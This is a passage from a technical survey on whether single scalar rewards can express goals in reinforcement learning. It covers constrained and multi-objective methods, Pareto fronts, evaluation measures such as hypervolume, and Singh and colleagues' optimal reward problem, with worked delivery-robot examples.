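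The algorithm requires the acceptable policies to tie, and to beat by some margin every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state. It doesn't need to compare every pair of policies. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, then finds the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is zero, no reward expresses the task. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But if the designer may use only a fixed, finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for it.

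Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid world in which the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They designated two policies as acceptable, both extremely cautious near the fire. Next to it, the agent moves in a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. The agent quickly learned one of these policies with the designed reward, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a slightly different policy. They acknowledge that the faster learning is unsurprising, because the designed reward already contains a lot of information about the acceptable policies.

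The algorithm also requires a model of how the environment responds to every action. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable one.

### Rankings built from several rewards

Suppose a firm uses separate rewards for deliveries and safety, and ranks policies by their expected returns on both. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward on the same states reproduces this ranking, then some weighted sum of the two rewards does too.

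Their proof also uses the linearity of expected return in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Policies that tie on every separate reward must also tie on the single one. Because of this linearity, the single return must then be a weighted sum of the separate returns. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed under similar conditions that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

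The theorem implies that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can rank policies by their worst result on any objective, by how many targets they meet, by one objective subject to a minimum on another, or by giving one objective strict priority over another.

The worst-result rule fails even in a problem with one step. Suppose a robot has time for one trip, and going north pays (1, 0) while going south pays (0, 1), with one entry for each neighbourhood. If it goes north with probability *p*, its expected returns are *p* and 1 − *p*. The smaller of these is largest at *p* = ½, so a fifty-fifty mix is strictly best. A weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂ gives

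w₁p + w₂(1 − p) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)p

This is linear in *p*. If w₁ is larger, the robot should always go north, and if w₂ is larger, it should always go south. If they are equal, every mix scores the same, including the two that leave one neighbourhood with nothing.

The rule is about fairness on average, since any single trip serves only one neighbourhood. If the firm scored each day by its worst-served neighbourhood, the score would always be 0 and all policies would tie. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates objectives that apply the rule to each run and then average the results from those that average first and then apply the rule. This order determines whether adding memory can help.

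### Limits on an average

A *constrained Markov decision process* has one reward to maximise and one or more others whose expected returns must stay above set thresholds. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why the obvious way to convert these problems to a single reward fails.

The obvious way to include a constraint in a single reward is to add a bonus for the required behavior. Suppose a daily inspection costs 1, and the rules require an inspection on at least half of all days on average. The cheapest policy that satisfies the rule inspects each day with probability ½. If the bonus per inspection is less than 1, the agent never inspects. If it is more than 1, the agent always inspects. If it is exactly 1, the bonus cancels the cost, so every policy earns the same reward and the agent has no reason to choose the cheapest one that satisfies the rule.

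Bowling and colleagues trace the conflict to the independence axiom. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R). It must maximise its expected base reward while keeping the expected value of a separate, second reward at 0 or above.

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even chance of RL or RR is better than LL for certain. The even chance has an expected base reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0, so it meets the limit. LL has a higher base reward but breaks the limit.

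Mixing each option equally with RR reverses the preference. The even chance becomes a lottery with a base reward of 0.25 and a second reward of 0.5. LL becomes an even chance of LL or RR, with a base reward of 0.5 and a second reward of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one made from LL has the higher base reward. Any ranking by expected utility would have kept the original order, because both options were mixed with RR in the same proportion.

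Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. The ones that don't fit are therefore not counterexamples to their theorem. But a regulator who limits average emissions still has a requirement to be met, and no single reward on those histories can rank the options as the regulator would.

### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate also consider a designer who would prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble's expected return is higher, at 5.5, so an ordinary agent takes it. Economists usually model such caution by applying a curved utility function to the outcome. With a square root, for example, the reliable option has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

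Skalse and Abate proved that a second reward function can't build this curve into the return if the discount γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable endless runs in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Such a change, called *affine*, doesn't alter any choice between gambles. The theorem therefore excludes all the standard risk-averse utilities, including the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic ones. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the condition on the discount is necessary, but in practice γ is usually at least 0.9.

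If a robot's utility is the square root of its number of deliveries, the first delivery adds 1 and the fourth adds about 0.27. A reward that depends only on the latest step has to be the same for both deliveries, so it cannot express this utility unless the state includes a count of deliveries.

### What the agent could have done

Some instructions are about what is possible. A robot told to "always be able to return to the depot" must avoid places from which it couldn't return, but it doesn't have to go back. Skalse and Abate call such instructions *modal tasks* and represent them by a reward that may depend on the environment's rules as well as on the state and action.

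In any one environment, an ordinary reward can do the same job. For the depot instruction, the designer could list every place from which the robot cannot return and penalize entering it. But if a new barrier turns another street into a dead end, the list is out of date. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward works in all environments unless the task does not actually depend on the environment's rules. They also argue that needing such a list defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in an environment that nobody has fully described.

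Modal instructions are useful when the designer's knowledge is imperfect. For example, a robot may slide off a ledge more easily than it does in simulation. A robot that has only learned not to fall may drive along the edge, but one that has learned to stay away from places where it could quickly get into trouble has some margin for the simulator's error.

A 2022 workshop version of the argument, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, used the same three classes of task and claimed to disprove the hypothesis outright. The later paper presents them as showing the limits of scalar, Markov rewards. This narrower claim is better because the proofs keep the set of states fixed and don't cover cases where a designer can add to it.

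### Several rewards with limits

The two-depot task requires an intermediate amount of charging, at one depot but not both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) expresses this with a vector reward and a lower limit on the return for each entry. Suppose the reward is (1, −1) for charging and (0, 0) for not charging, and γ is 0.9. The discounted return on the first entry is 0 for never charging, about 5.3 or 4.7 for charging at one depot (depending on whether that depot comes first), and 10 for charging at both. The return on the second entry is always the negative of the first. Miura requires at least 2 on the first entry and at least −8 on the second, so the first must be between 2 and 8. Only the two acceptable policies meet both limits.

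Miura proved that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. It needs at most one entry per unacceptable policy. It can fail for policies that act at random, because limits that admit two policies also admit any policy whose average visits lie between theirs, even if the designer considers that policy unacceptable. The method also doesn't rank the policies within each group.

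Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and determined, for every pair, whether one can express all the policy rankings that the other can. Many of the practical options can each express rankings that others can't. For example, *linear temporal logic* is a language for statements about a run, such as "eventually reach the depot and never enter the park". Each run either satisfies the statement or doesn't, so in a deterministic environment the language can't put three deterministic policies in strict order. An objective based on average reward per step over an endless run can, but it ignores anything that happens only at the start.

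One of the most expressive formalisms applies an arbitrary function to the expected returns of several rewards, but to reach its full expressive power it needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For an environment with 100 states and four actions, that is 40,000 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy are intractable in general, and they argue that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They proved their results about expressiveness, but their claims about optimisation are informed judgements because they did not study it systematically.

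### Reward machines as added memory

A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and gives a scalar reward a small memory. Each time a relevant event happens, the machine moves to a new internal state and outputs a reward that may depend on the state it was in. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) proposed showing this structure to the agent in *Reward Machines*, whereas most methods treat the reward function as a black box.

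*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market. Reaching the market gives a reward of 1 with gold, 1.1 with platinum, and 0 if the agent skipped a step. A reward based only on the agent's position would have to be the same every time the agent reached the market. A reward machine moves to one state when the agent finds equipment and to another when it finds ore. If the agent's state includes both its position and the machine's state, the reward is Markov again and standard algorithms apply.

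The agent can also learn faster this way. When it walks onto the market square without any ore, it can use the machine to work out what reward the same step would have brought if it had been carrying gold or platinum. It can then update its estimates for all three cases from one step. Toro Icarte and Klassen report that using the structure sped up learning and produced better policies.

Somebody has to write the reward machine, or the agent has to infer it from experience. Inference is difficult if the rewards are noisy. If the price of gold varies, for example, a method that assumes fixed rewards may find no machine that fits, or may keep adding states to explain the noise. Corazza and colleagues let each transition give a random reward. Their method outperformed existing ones in two case studies, but it requires a bound on the noise in advance.

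A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can follow sequences, loops and conditions but can't count without limit. It also can't express some goals that need no counting. Suppose a robot that runs forever must never enter a park. If its probability of entering at each step rises from zero to one in a million, it will almost certainly enter eventually, so its chance of success falls from 1 to 0. The discounted return from a reward machine would barely change. Subramani and colleagues proved that small changes to a policy always have small effects on a reward machine's score, so it can't reproduce some rankings of policies that contain such jumps.

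### Whether a larger state restores the single reward

The main reply to these results is that the states omit relevant information. The two depots can be handled like the taste for variety. The state records what the robot did at the last depot, and the designer rewards doing the opposite. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later resolved the counterexample with a similar construction. Adding the direction of travel to the state fixes the grid task in the same way.

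The reply also works for risk aversion towards the outcome of each run. If the state includes the number of deliveries so far, the designer can set the reward to 1 for the first delivery, about 0.41 for the second, and so on, so that the total is the square root of the number of deliveries. With discounting, the state must also include the discounted total and the number of steps. Skalse and Abate discuss a special case in which the original states already contain this information. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history and the reward can apply any transformation to the return. They object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it would not produce the same behaviour in other environments. A running total avoids most of this objection because it requires no map, but it multiplies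 the number of states. If a robot can make up to 20 deliveries a day, each location becomes 21 states.

Purpose-built methods can sometimes avoid this. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025) covers tasks such as reaching two targets, or reaching one and staying safe afterwards, without writing the objective as a sum of rewards. Its method breaks each task into simpler problems and learns them together. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to jump into one target without diving, so that it could still reach another. An ordinary reward would also be possible here with a record of the targets already reached, so the reason to use the special method is that it may make learning easier.

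A larger state does not help when the rule applies to averages over runs. A scalar reward still gives each complete history a number and ranks policies by the average of those numbers. The value of a mix of policies is then the average of their values, so a fifty-fifty mix of two policies can't be better than both. A scalar reward therefore can't express the worst-result rule or limits on an expected return. It also can't express an example from Subramani and colleagues, in which a designer wants some outcome to have a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above 0.5 it is.

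A designer who already knows that the right policy is a fifty-fifty mix could add a coin toss to the state and reward the agent for following the result, but this expresses the task only in the trivial sense of making a known policy optimal.

Bowling and colleagues' own example of risk falls between these cases. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, it should choose the opposite number, so that the total is always 1. They conclude that adding the first number to the state solves the problem. This makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce a full ranking by mean minus variance. Under that rule, a certain 0 scores 0, and so does an even chance of 0 or 2, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. An even mix of the two has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.25. Any scalar reward that scored the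 first two options equally would give the mix the same score.

For modal tasks, remembering more of the past is not enough. Suppose a robot drives through a gate and never turns round. Its history is the same whether or not the gate locked behind it, but it can still return only if the gate did not lock. The designer can add "the gate is locked" to the state, but has to know which gates lock. The agent could instead learn which gates lock and compute the reward from its own model, but the reward would then be only as accurate as the model.

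Adding to the state can also make planning much harder. In a constrained problem, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which Szepesvári points out is difficult to justify to customers or to explain after an accident. Without randomness, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) adds to each state the value that the policy still has to deliver from there, so that an algorithm can solve the problem one state at a time. The number of possible actions then grows exponentially, because each action must also divide the remaining value among the states that might follow. To run in polynomial time, the method has to approximate and round.

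Whether a limit on an average needs more than one reward can also depend on what is treated as the agent. A city might license 1,000 delivery robots and allow an average of 0.01 injuries per robot per year. For a single robot, this is a limit on an expected value, and recording the robot's own history cannot turn it into a scalar reward. For the fleet, it is close to a limit of ten injuries a year. An operator who trains the fleet as one agent can include the injury count in the fleet's state and set a large penalty for the eleventh injury, but each robot's reward then depends on what the other 999 have done.

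## Keeping several rewards separate

When no single reward expresses a goal, or nobody yet knows how to weight the goal's parts, a designer can keep the parts separate. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, after each step the environment returns a *vector reward*, a list with one number for each objective. The agent adds up each entry separately over time, so returns and values are also lists. Somebody still has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another, but that decision can wait until the designer has seen which trade-offs are possible.

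### The Pareto front

For example, a delivery robot might serve two neighbourhoods, north and south, and receive a separate reward for deliveries in each. It has three possible policies. Policy A stays in the north all day and has a return of (10, 0). Policy B stays in the south and has a return of (0, 10). Policy C serves both, loses time crossing town, and has a return of (4, 4).

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. C would dominate a fourth policy with a return of (3, 4), so a firm that values deliveries in both neighbourhoods would never choose the fourth. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

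To choose from the front, the firm needs a *scalarisation*, a rule that turns several rewards into one number, usually a weighted sum. If the north has weight w and the south 1 − w, then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever the weights are. The higher of A's and B's scores is always at least 5, so no weighted sum selects C. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B, in a *concave* region of the front.

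Other rules do select C. One is to maximise the smaller of a policy's two scores, which is 0 for A and B and 4 for C. Another, *Chebyshev scalarisation*, measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point, here (10, 10), and multiplies each shortfall by the weight of its objective. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, that shortfall is 5 for A and B and 3 for C. The rule selects C whenever the weight on the north is between 0.375 and 0.625.

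The number of policies worth keeping therefore depends on the rules that users might apply. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a *coverage set* as one that contains a best policy for every such rule. If all users apply weighted sums, A and B are enough. If users might apply any rule that counts more deliveries as better, the set also needs C, unless the robot is allowed to act at random.

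If the firm tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and B, the average return is (5, 5), which dominates C. Hayes and colleagues point out that, when only averages matter, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums select can generally replace the rest of the front. But random choices are not always acceptable. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and a town would not want a dam controller that might empty the reservoir, even if its average return were good.

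### Averaging first or scoring each run first

Suppose the firm maximises the smaller score. If it averages each score over many days and then takes the smaller average, the coin toss gives (5, 5) and gets 5, which beats C's 4. If it takes the smaller score each day and then averages, the coin toss gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) and gets 0 either way, so C's 4 is better.

The field has a name for each approach. With u for the scalarisation rule, also called the *utility function*, and G for the vector return of one run, they are:

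Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

For a weighted sum, scoring the average returns always gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual runs, so the choice between them matters only for other scoring rules. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's average returns are 1.5 times another's on both objectives, yet the policy with the higher averages scores zero on every run.

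The right criterion depends on whether the person affected cares about the average result over many runs or the result of each run. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately. A patient who will have a treatment only once also cares about the individual outcome.

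Both criteria make learning harder when the rule is not a weighted sum. Under ESR, the best action depends on what the robot has already earned. After four deliveries in the north, for example, it should go south. The critic's usual update therefore fails unless the state includes the rewards so far. Under SER, a good choice in one situation can also depend on what the robot would do in others. For example, a day spent entirely in the north is useful only if the robot spends other days in the south.

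*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, applying the rule at every step and then adding up the results. Under "maximise the smaller score", C then gets a total of 0 if it delivers parcels one at a time, because no single step brings a parcel to both neighbourhoods. Scoring each step suits harms that depend on intensity at one moment, such as crash injuries, because many light bumps do not add up to the injuries of one hard crash.

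Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can need all three criteria at once. In their example, three workers of different skill share three toxic tasks over 30 days. Harm rises sharply around a daily dose of 25 and a monthly dose of 400. An agent that scored each day separately kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skill. Based on the paper's figures, the most skilled worker then averaged about 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold, but received about 525 over the month. An agent that scored each month rotated the workers and kept their totals near 400, but exceeded the daily threshold on some days. An agent that first averaged over months protected two workers but overexposed the least experienced one.

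Combining all three criteria didn't protect everyone either, and the agent gave the least experienced worker even more of the dangerous work. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, a need that a manager looking at only one criterion might miss. They used only three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences between the schedules may come from the algorithms.

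### How an agent learns many trade-offs

The most direct method trains one policy per trade-off. The designer picks a set of weights, trains an ordinary agent on the weighted sum of the rewards, and records the vector return of the policy it learns. After repeating this for other weights, the designer discards the dominated policies and lets the user choose from the rest.

Much of this training can be wasted. With 11 evenly spaced weights, the delivery robot would learn A five times, B five times, and one or the other at the tie. Hayes and colleagues trained 30 policies to run a simulated dam, which had to avoid floods and meet the demand for water. They drew the weights at random, and most of the policies ended up at nearly the same trade-off. An evolutionary method that explicitly favoured variety found a wider range of trade-offs in one training run. Designers can also save time by starting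 each new policy from an earlier one with similar weights.

*Pareto Q-learning* finds many policies in one run. For each state and action, it stores a set of the vector returns that could follow and deletes any that another dominates. At the depot, for example, the entry for "go north" might contain both (10, 0) and (4, 4). The method needs no weights, but its table becomes very large when there are many states.

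A newer approach trains one neural network that takes the weights on the objectives as an input. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. At the start of each episode, the training program draws random weights. The network receives the state and the weights and chooses an action, and the environment returns a vector reward. A critic with one output per objective estimates the return on each. The critic also takes the weights as an input, because they affect how the agent will act and therefore the returns it will get.

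The program then computes an *advantage* for each objective, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. It multiplies the advantages by the weights, adds them up, and makes actions with a positive total more likely. After training, a user can enter any weights and change them during a run. De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from favoring dropping pieces quickly and making combos to favoring rotating pieces. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often, without retraining.

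A network that learns from weighted sums misses the same trade-offs that weighted sums miss. As the weight on the north rises past one half, the ideal delivery robot jumps from B straight to A. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed Chebyshev rule. For problems small enough to write out as a table, and under mild conditions on the weights, it proves that each set of weights has exactly one best vector return, which changes gradually as the weights change. In the delivery example, if the robot can mix A and B, the best mix under the ordinary Chebyshev rule chooses A with probability w, the weight on the north, so raising that weight from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the share of northern days from 40% to 60%.

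All these methods need separate rewards from the start of training. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) note that people often discover other preferences only after training an agent for one objective. Their method then builds a set of trade-offs from the policies, critics and stored experience of existing specialist agents. They tested it on five simulated robot tasks.

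### What the measures hide

When there is a single reward, the agent with the higher return is better. Comparing two sets of policies requires a measure, and the most common one is *hypervolume*. With two objectives, it is the area covered by all the points that are above a chosen reference point on both objectives and that some policy in the set matches or beats on both.

The choice of reference point can change which set has the larger hypervolume. With the reference at (−1, −1), the set containing A and B has an area of 21, and C alone has an area of 25. With the reference at (−10, −10), the areas are 300 and 196. Hypervolume also has no direct meaning for a user. In the dam experiment, one step of training almost doubled the average user's utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30%.

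*Expected utility* addresses this by averaging, over all possible users, the value each user places on their favourite policy in the set. If users apply weighted sums and all weights are equally likely, the set of A and B has an expected utility of 7.5, and adding C changes nothing. If every user instead maximises the smaller score, A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 4, so a wrong assumption about users can make the result misleading.

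Expected utility also assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set for them. Suppose a faulty network gives B to everyone who favours the north and A to everyone who favours the south. The set still contains both policies, so expected utility is still 7.5, but the average user gets only 2.5.

de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether such failures show up in practice. They compared a network that takes weights as input with an agent trained on a single reward, which cannot respond to weights at all. They trained 30 copies of each, selected the best ones, and evaluated them in three games: Tetris, Snake and a team battle game (MOBA).

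| Game | Hypervolume: single reward | Hypervolume: weights as input | Expected utility: single reward | Expected utility: weights as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 |

In two of the three games, the agent that ignores the user scored higher on both measures. This agent often achieved better returns, which the measures capture, but they do not measure whether a user can steer an agent. To test that, de las Heras Molins and colleagues used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to check whether a higher weight on an objective went with a higher return on it. In Tetris, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.87 for all three objectives. In Snake, it was 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so users who gave the latter more weight tended to get a lower return on it.

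### Experiments at small and large scale

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared weighted sums, Chebyshev scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning in environments with a finite number of states and actions. For the two scalarisation rules, they trained one policy per weight setting, with 11 settings for two objectives and 64 for three. They averaged the results over ten trials.

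Their first environment was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine loses a point for every step and the more valuable treasure lies farther away. The environment's front has ten solutions and is concave, like the front in the delivery example.

| Method | Solutions found (of 10) | Hypervolume (maximum 801.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |

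The weighted sum found only the nearest and the farthest treasure, as the theory predicts. It still reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so a researcher who looked only at that measure might not notice that eight of the ten solutions were missing.

The poor result for Chebyshev scalarisation is harder to explain, because the rule can select solutions in a concave region. One likely reason is that Shah and Jeewa applied it inside ordinary Q-learning, which assumes that scores add up over time. Hayes and colleagues warn that this assumption fails for rules other than weighted sums. Both scalarisation methods also found some solutions early in training and later lost them.

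The second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and many more states. Here the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. Each method found only about a dozen solutions from its 64 settings. Pareto Q-learning could not handle that many states. Shah and Jeewa recommend methods that learn all the solutions in one run, but their evidence comes from one small environment with an entirely concave front.

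For larger problems, researchers mostly use a single network with weighted sums. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this method's main weakness in practice is how it learns. If an action helps one objective and hurts another, the two advantages partly cancel when added. In their tests on simulated robots, the objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps, and adding the advantages early removed 60% to 65% of their total size.

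A weighted sum is supposed to trade gains against losses, so cancellation is not an error in itself. But the standard training algorithm limits how far each update can move the policy, so it matters whether the weights are applied before or after that limit. Ambadkar and colleagues apply the limit to each objective separately and only then multiply by the weights. They also penalize the network for behaving the same way under different weights.

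They compared their method with five others, all given the same amount of experience. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, their method's hypervolume was about 2.5 times that of the best competitor, and on a simulated humanoid it was nearly double. When they removed either of the two changes, the humanoid network collapsed to a single trade-off. This supports their diagnosis, although the method still uses weighted sums and cannot select a policy like C.

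The largest test was a building-control task with nine objectives. Three of the five competing methods failed to finish within five days. The new method had 22% more hypervolume than the better of the other two but less than 2% more expected utility, so the average user would hardly notice the difference. For complex humanoid control, *PCHC* (2026) says that finding the exact Pareto front is practically infeasible and aims only to approximate it.

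### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Vamplew and colleagues accept Silver and colleagues' point that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They reply that weighted sums miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front and cannot express a strict order of priority.

How serious this objection is depends on the criterion. If the firm scores each day separately, it can add the day's deliveries to the state and give a single reward in the evening equal to the smaller count. An ordinary agent then learns C. Mertens and colleagues cite a general construction of this kind from 2023. If the firm scores long-run averages, the objection holds, because Skalse and Abate proved that a scalar reward can reproduce such a ranking only if a weighted sum can.

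Vamplew and colleagues are right that vector rewards are the more general form of feedback, since a scalar reward is a vector with one entry. But a vector reward describes a goal less completely than a scalar reward does, because the agent has no defined quantity to maximise until somebody supplies a rule for comparing vectors.

The third argument is that an agent with separate rewards can pursue its current goal while learning about others that may matter later. If the firm's priority moves from the north to the south, an agent that has already learned both A and B can switch at once. An agent that has received only one combined number has no record of how its actions affected each neighbourhood.

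A single reward can still work when the weights change if the weights are part of the state. The agent then receives one number per step, computed with the current weights, and learns how to behave for each setting. Hayes and colleagues describe a 2012 method that does this. The evaluator, however, still has to measure each objective separately to compute that number. Whether the agent receives one reward or several, it can adapt only to objectives that somebody listed beforehand. If the city introduces a noise limit and nobody has recorded noise, changing the weights will not help.

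### Who makes the final choice

An agent can take only one action at a time, so separate rewards must lead to a single decision at some point. Supporters of vector rewards accept this, but they disagree with standard practice about when the trade-offs between rewards should be made and who should make them. Hayes and colleagues say that vector values alone give only a partial ordering of policies, and that a user's utility function or a user's own choice must complete it.

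Engineers usually guess a reward, train an agent, and adjust the reward until the agent's behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this tests only a few of the possible trade-offs and leaves engineers to make a decision that belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. They give the example of controlling a clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. One team got acceptable results with a single reward, but a later study tried several scalarisation rules and found some better policies.

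Separate values also make decisions easier to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase that it could have swerved to avoid. An agent with one value function can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451. An agent with separate values can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it too much weight.

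None of this determines what weights the owner should choose. Glukhov (2022), who also criticises Silver and colleagues, argues in *Reward is not enough* that real-world rewards always have several dimensions and that the solution to their conflicts is "likely exogenous to the agent". A kitchen robot, for instance, cannot discover by trial and error how much cleanliness its owner would give up for speed. Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get the trade-offs wrong at first, so they propose that an overseer repeatedly choose a policy, review what it does, and adjust the choice, the training or the list of objectives. For example, Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic controller that keeps a city's overall pollution low but leaves it high around a school. The remedy is to make pollution near sensitive places a separate objective.

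Weights are also a poor way to express preferences, because their effects are hard to predict. Doubling the weight on electricity output does not double the output. In the delivery example, every weight on the north from 0.51 to 1 gives the same policy, and a weight just below 0.5 gives the opposite one. A user may find it easier to choose from the available returns. Hayes and colleagues advise running each policy again before showing its returns to users, because the critic's estimates may be wrong.

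Picking from a list becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible settings and nine have 43,758. Hayes and colleagues mention a study that considered 17 objectives for buying a tank, which would give more than five million settings. A network that takes the weights as input avoids a separate training run for each setting, but it has to learn the whole range of behaviour, and in the team battle game it therefore performed much worse than the agent with a single reward. For a traffic problem with 11 objectives, researchers instead used comparisons between pairs of solutions to fit a model of the user's utility, which turns the 11 values back into one number.

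## Signals built for the learner: drives, separate critics and learned update rules

A firm that judges its robot by a single number can still train it on a different number, on several numbers, or on targets that another network computes. Vector rewards keep objectives separate so that somebody can weigh them later. A designer can also split or change the signal only because the agent learns better that way, and such a split is not evidence that the objective has several parts.

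### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward for a given learner. They start with an agent that has a fixed learning method, a range of environments it might live in, and a *fitness function* F, which scores the agent's whole history. The agent never sees this score. It learns from a reward function r, and the *optimal reward* r* is whichever r leads to the highest expected fitness:

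r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from r in a randomly chosen environment. F is a single number representing the designer's objective or, in evolution, reproductive success.

In the first experiment, the agent lives in a six-by-six grid with some walls. One corner has food and another has water, and their positions differ from one life to the next. The agent gains one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and eating stops its hunger for one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It lives for 75,000 steps and uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state.

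Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many reward functions did better than those that rewarded the agent only for not being hungry, which is what fitness counts. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized a hungry agent for also being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. Some functions rewarded avoiding thirst so much that the agent did not eat often enough.

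An agent with unlimited time would not need the thirst penalty. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so a reward for not being hungry would teach the agent to drink as well. But credit for a meal is slow to reach the drink that made it possible, because each update passes value back by only one step. Suppose the water is five moves from the food and the agent takes the same route every time. The first successful trip raises only its estimate for eating, the next raises its estimate for the last move, and drinking gets no credit until about the seventh trip. With a thirst penalty, the agent learns that drinking is worthwhile as soon as it drinks.

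The reward function also encodes knowledge that is useful in every life. Water always helps, so a penalty for thirst is right wherever the agent is. The location of water differs between lives, so the agent has to learn it and store it in its value estimates.

The second experiment involved a much longer delay. Food was in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that half could raise its fitness. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes, which an observer might call curiosity, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent only began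 to learn when food appeared.

Singh and colleagues could search exhaustively because their reward functions had only a handful of entries. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a method that uses gradients instead. An agent with a random policy starts on a new task and learns from the current reward function for several updates. The program then calculates how a small change to the reward function would have changed the agent's success, adjusts the function, and repeats this for the rest of the agent's lifetime. An additional critic predicts success over the whole lifetime, so the program doesn't have to wait until the lifetime ends to adjust the function.

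Whatever the search method, the reward it finds suits one learner, because the definition of the optimal reward includes the agent's own learning method. An engineer who gives the robot a better memory may therefore have to search again. A bonus that helps a slow learner could mislead a fast one, which would quickly learn to collect the bonus at the expense of fitness.

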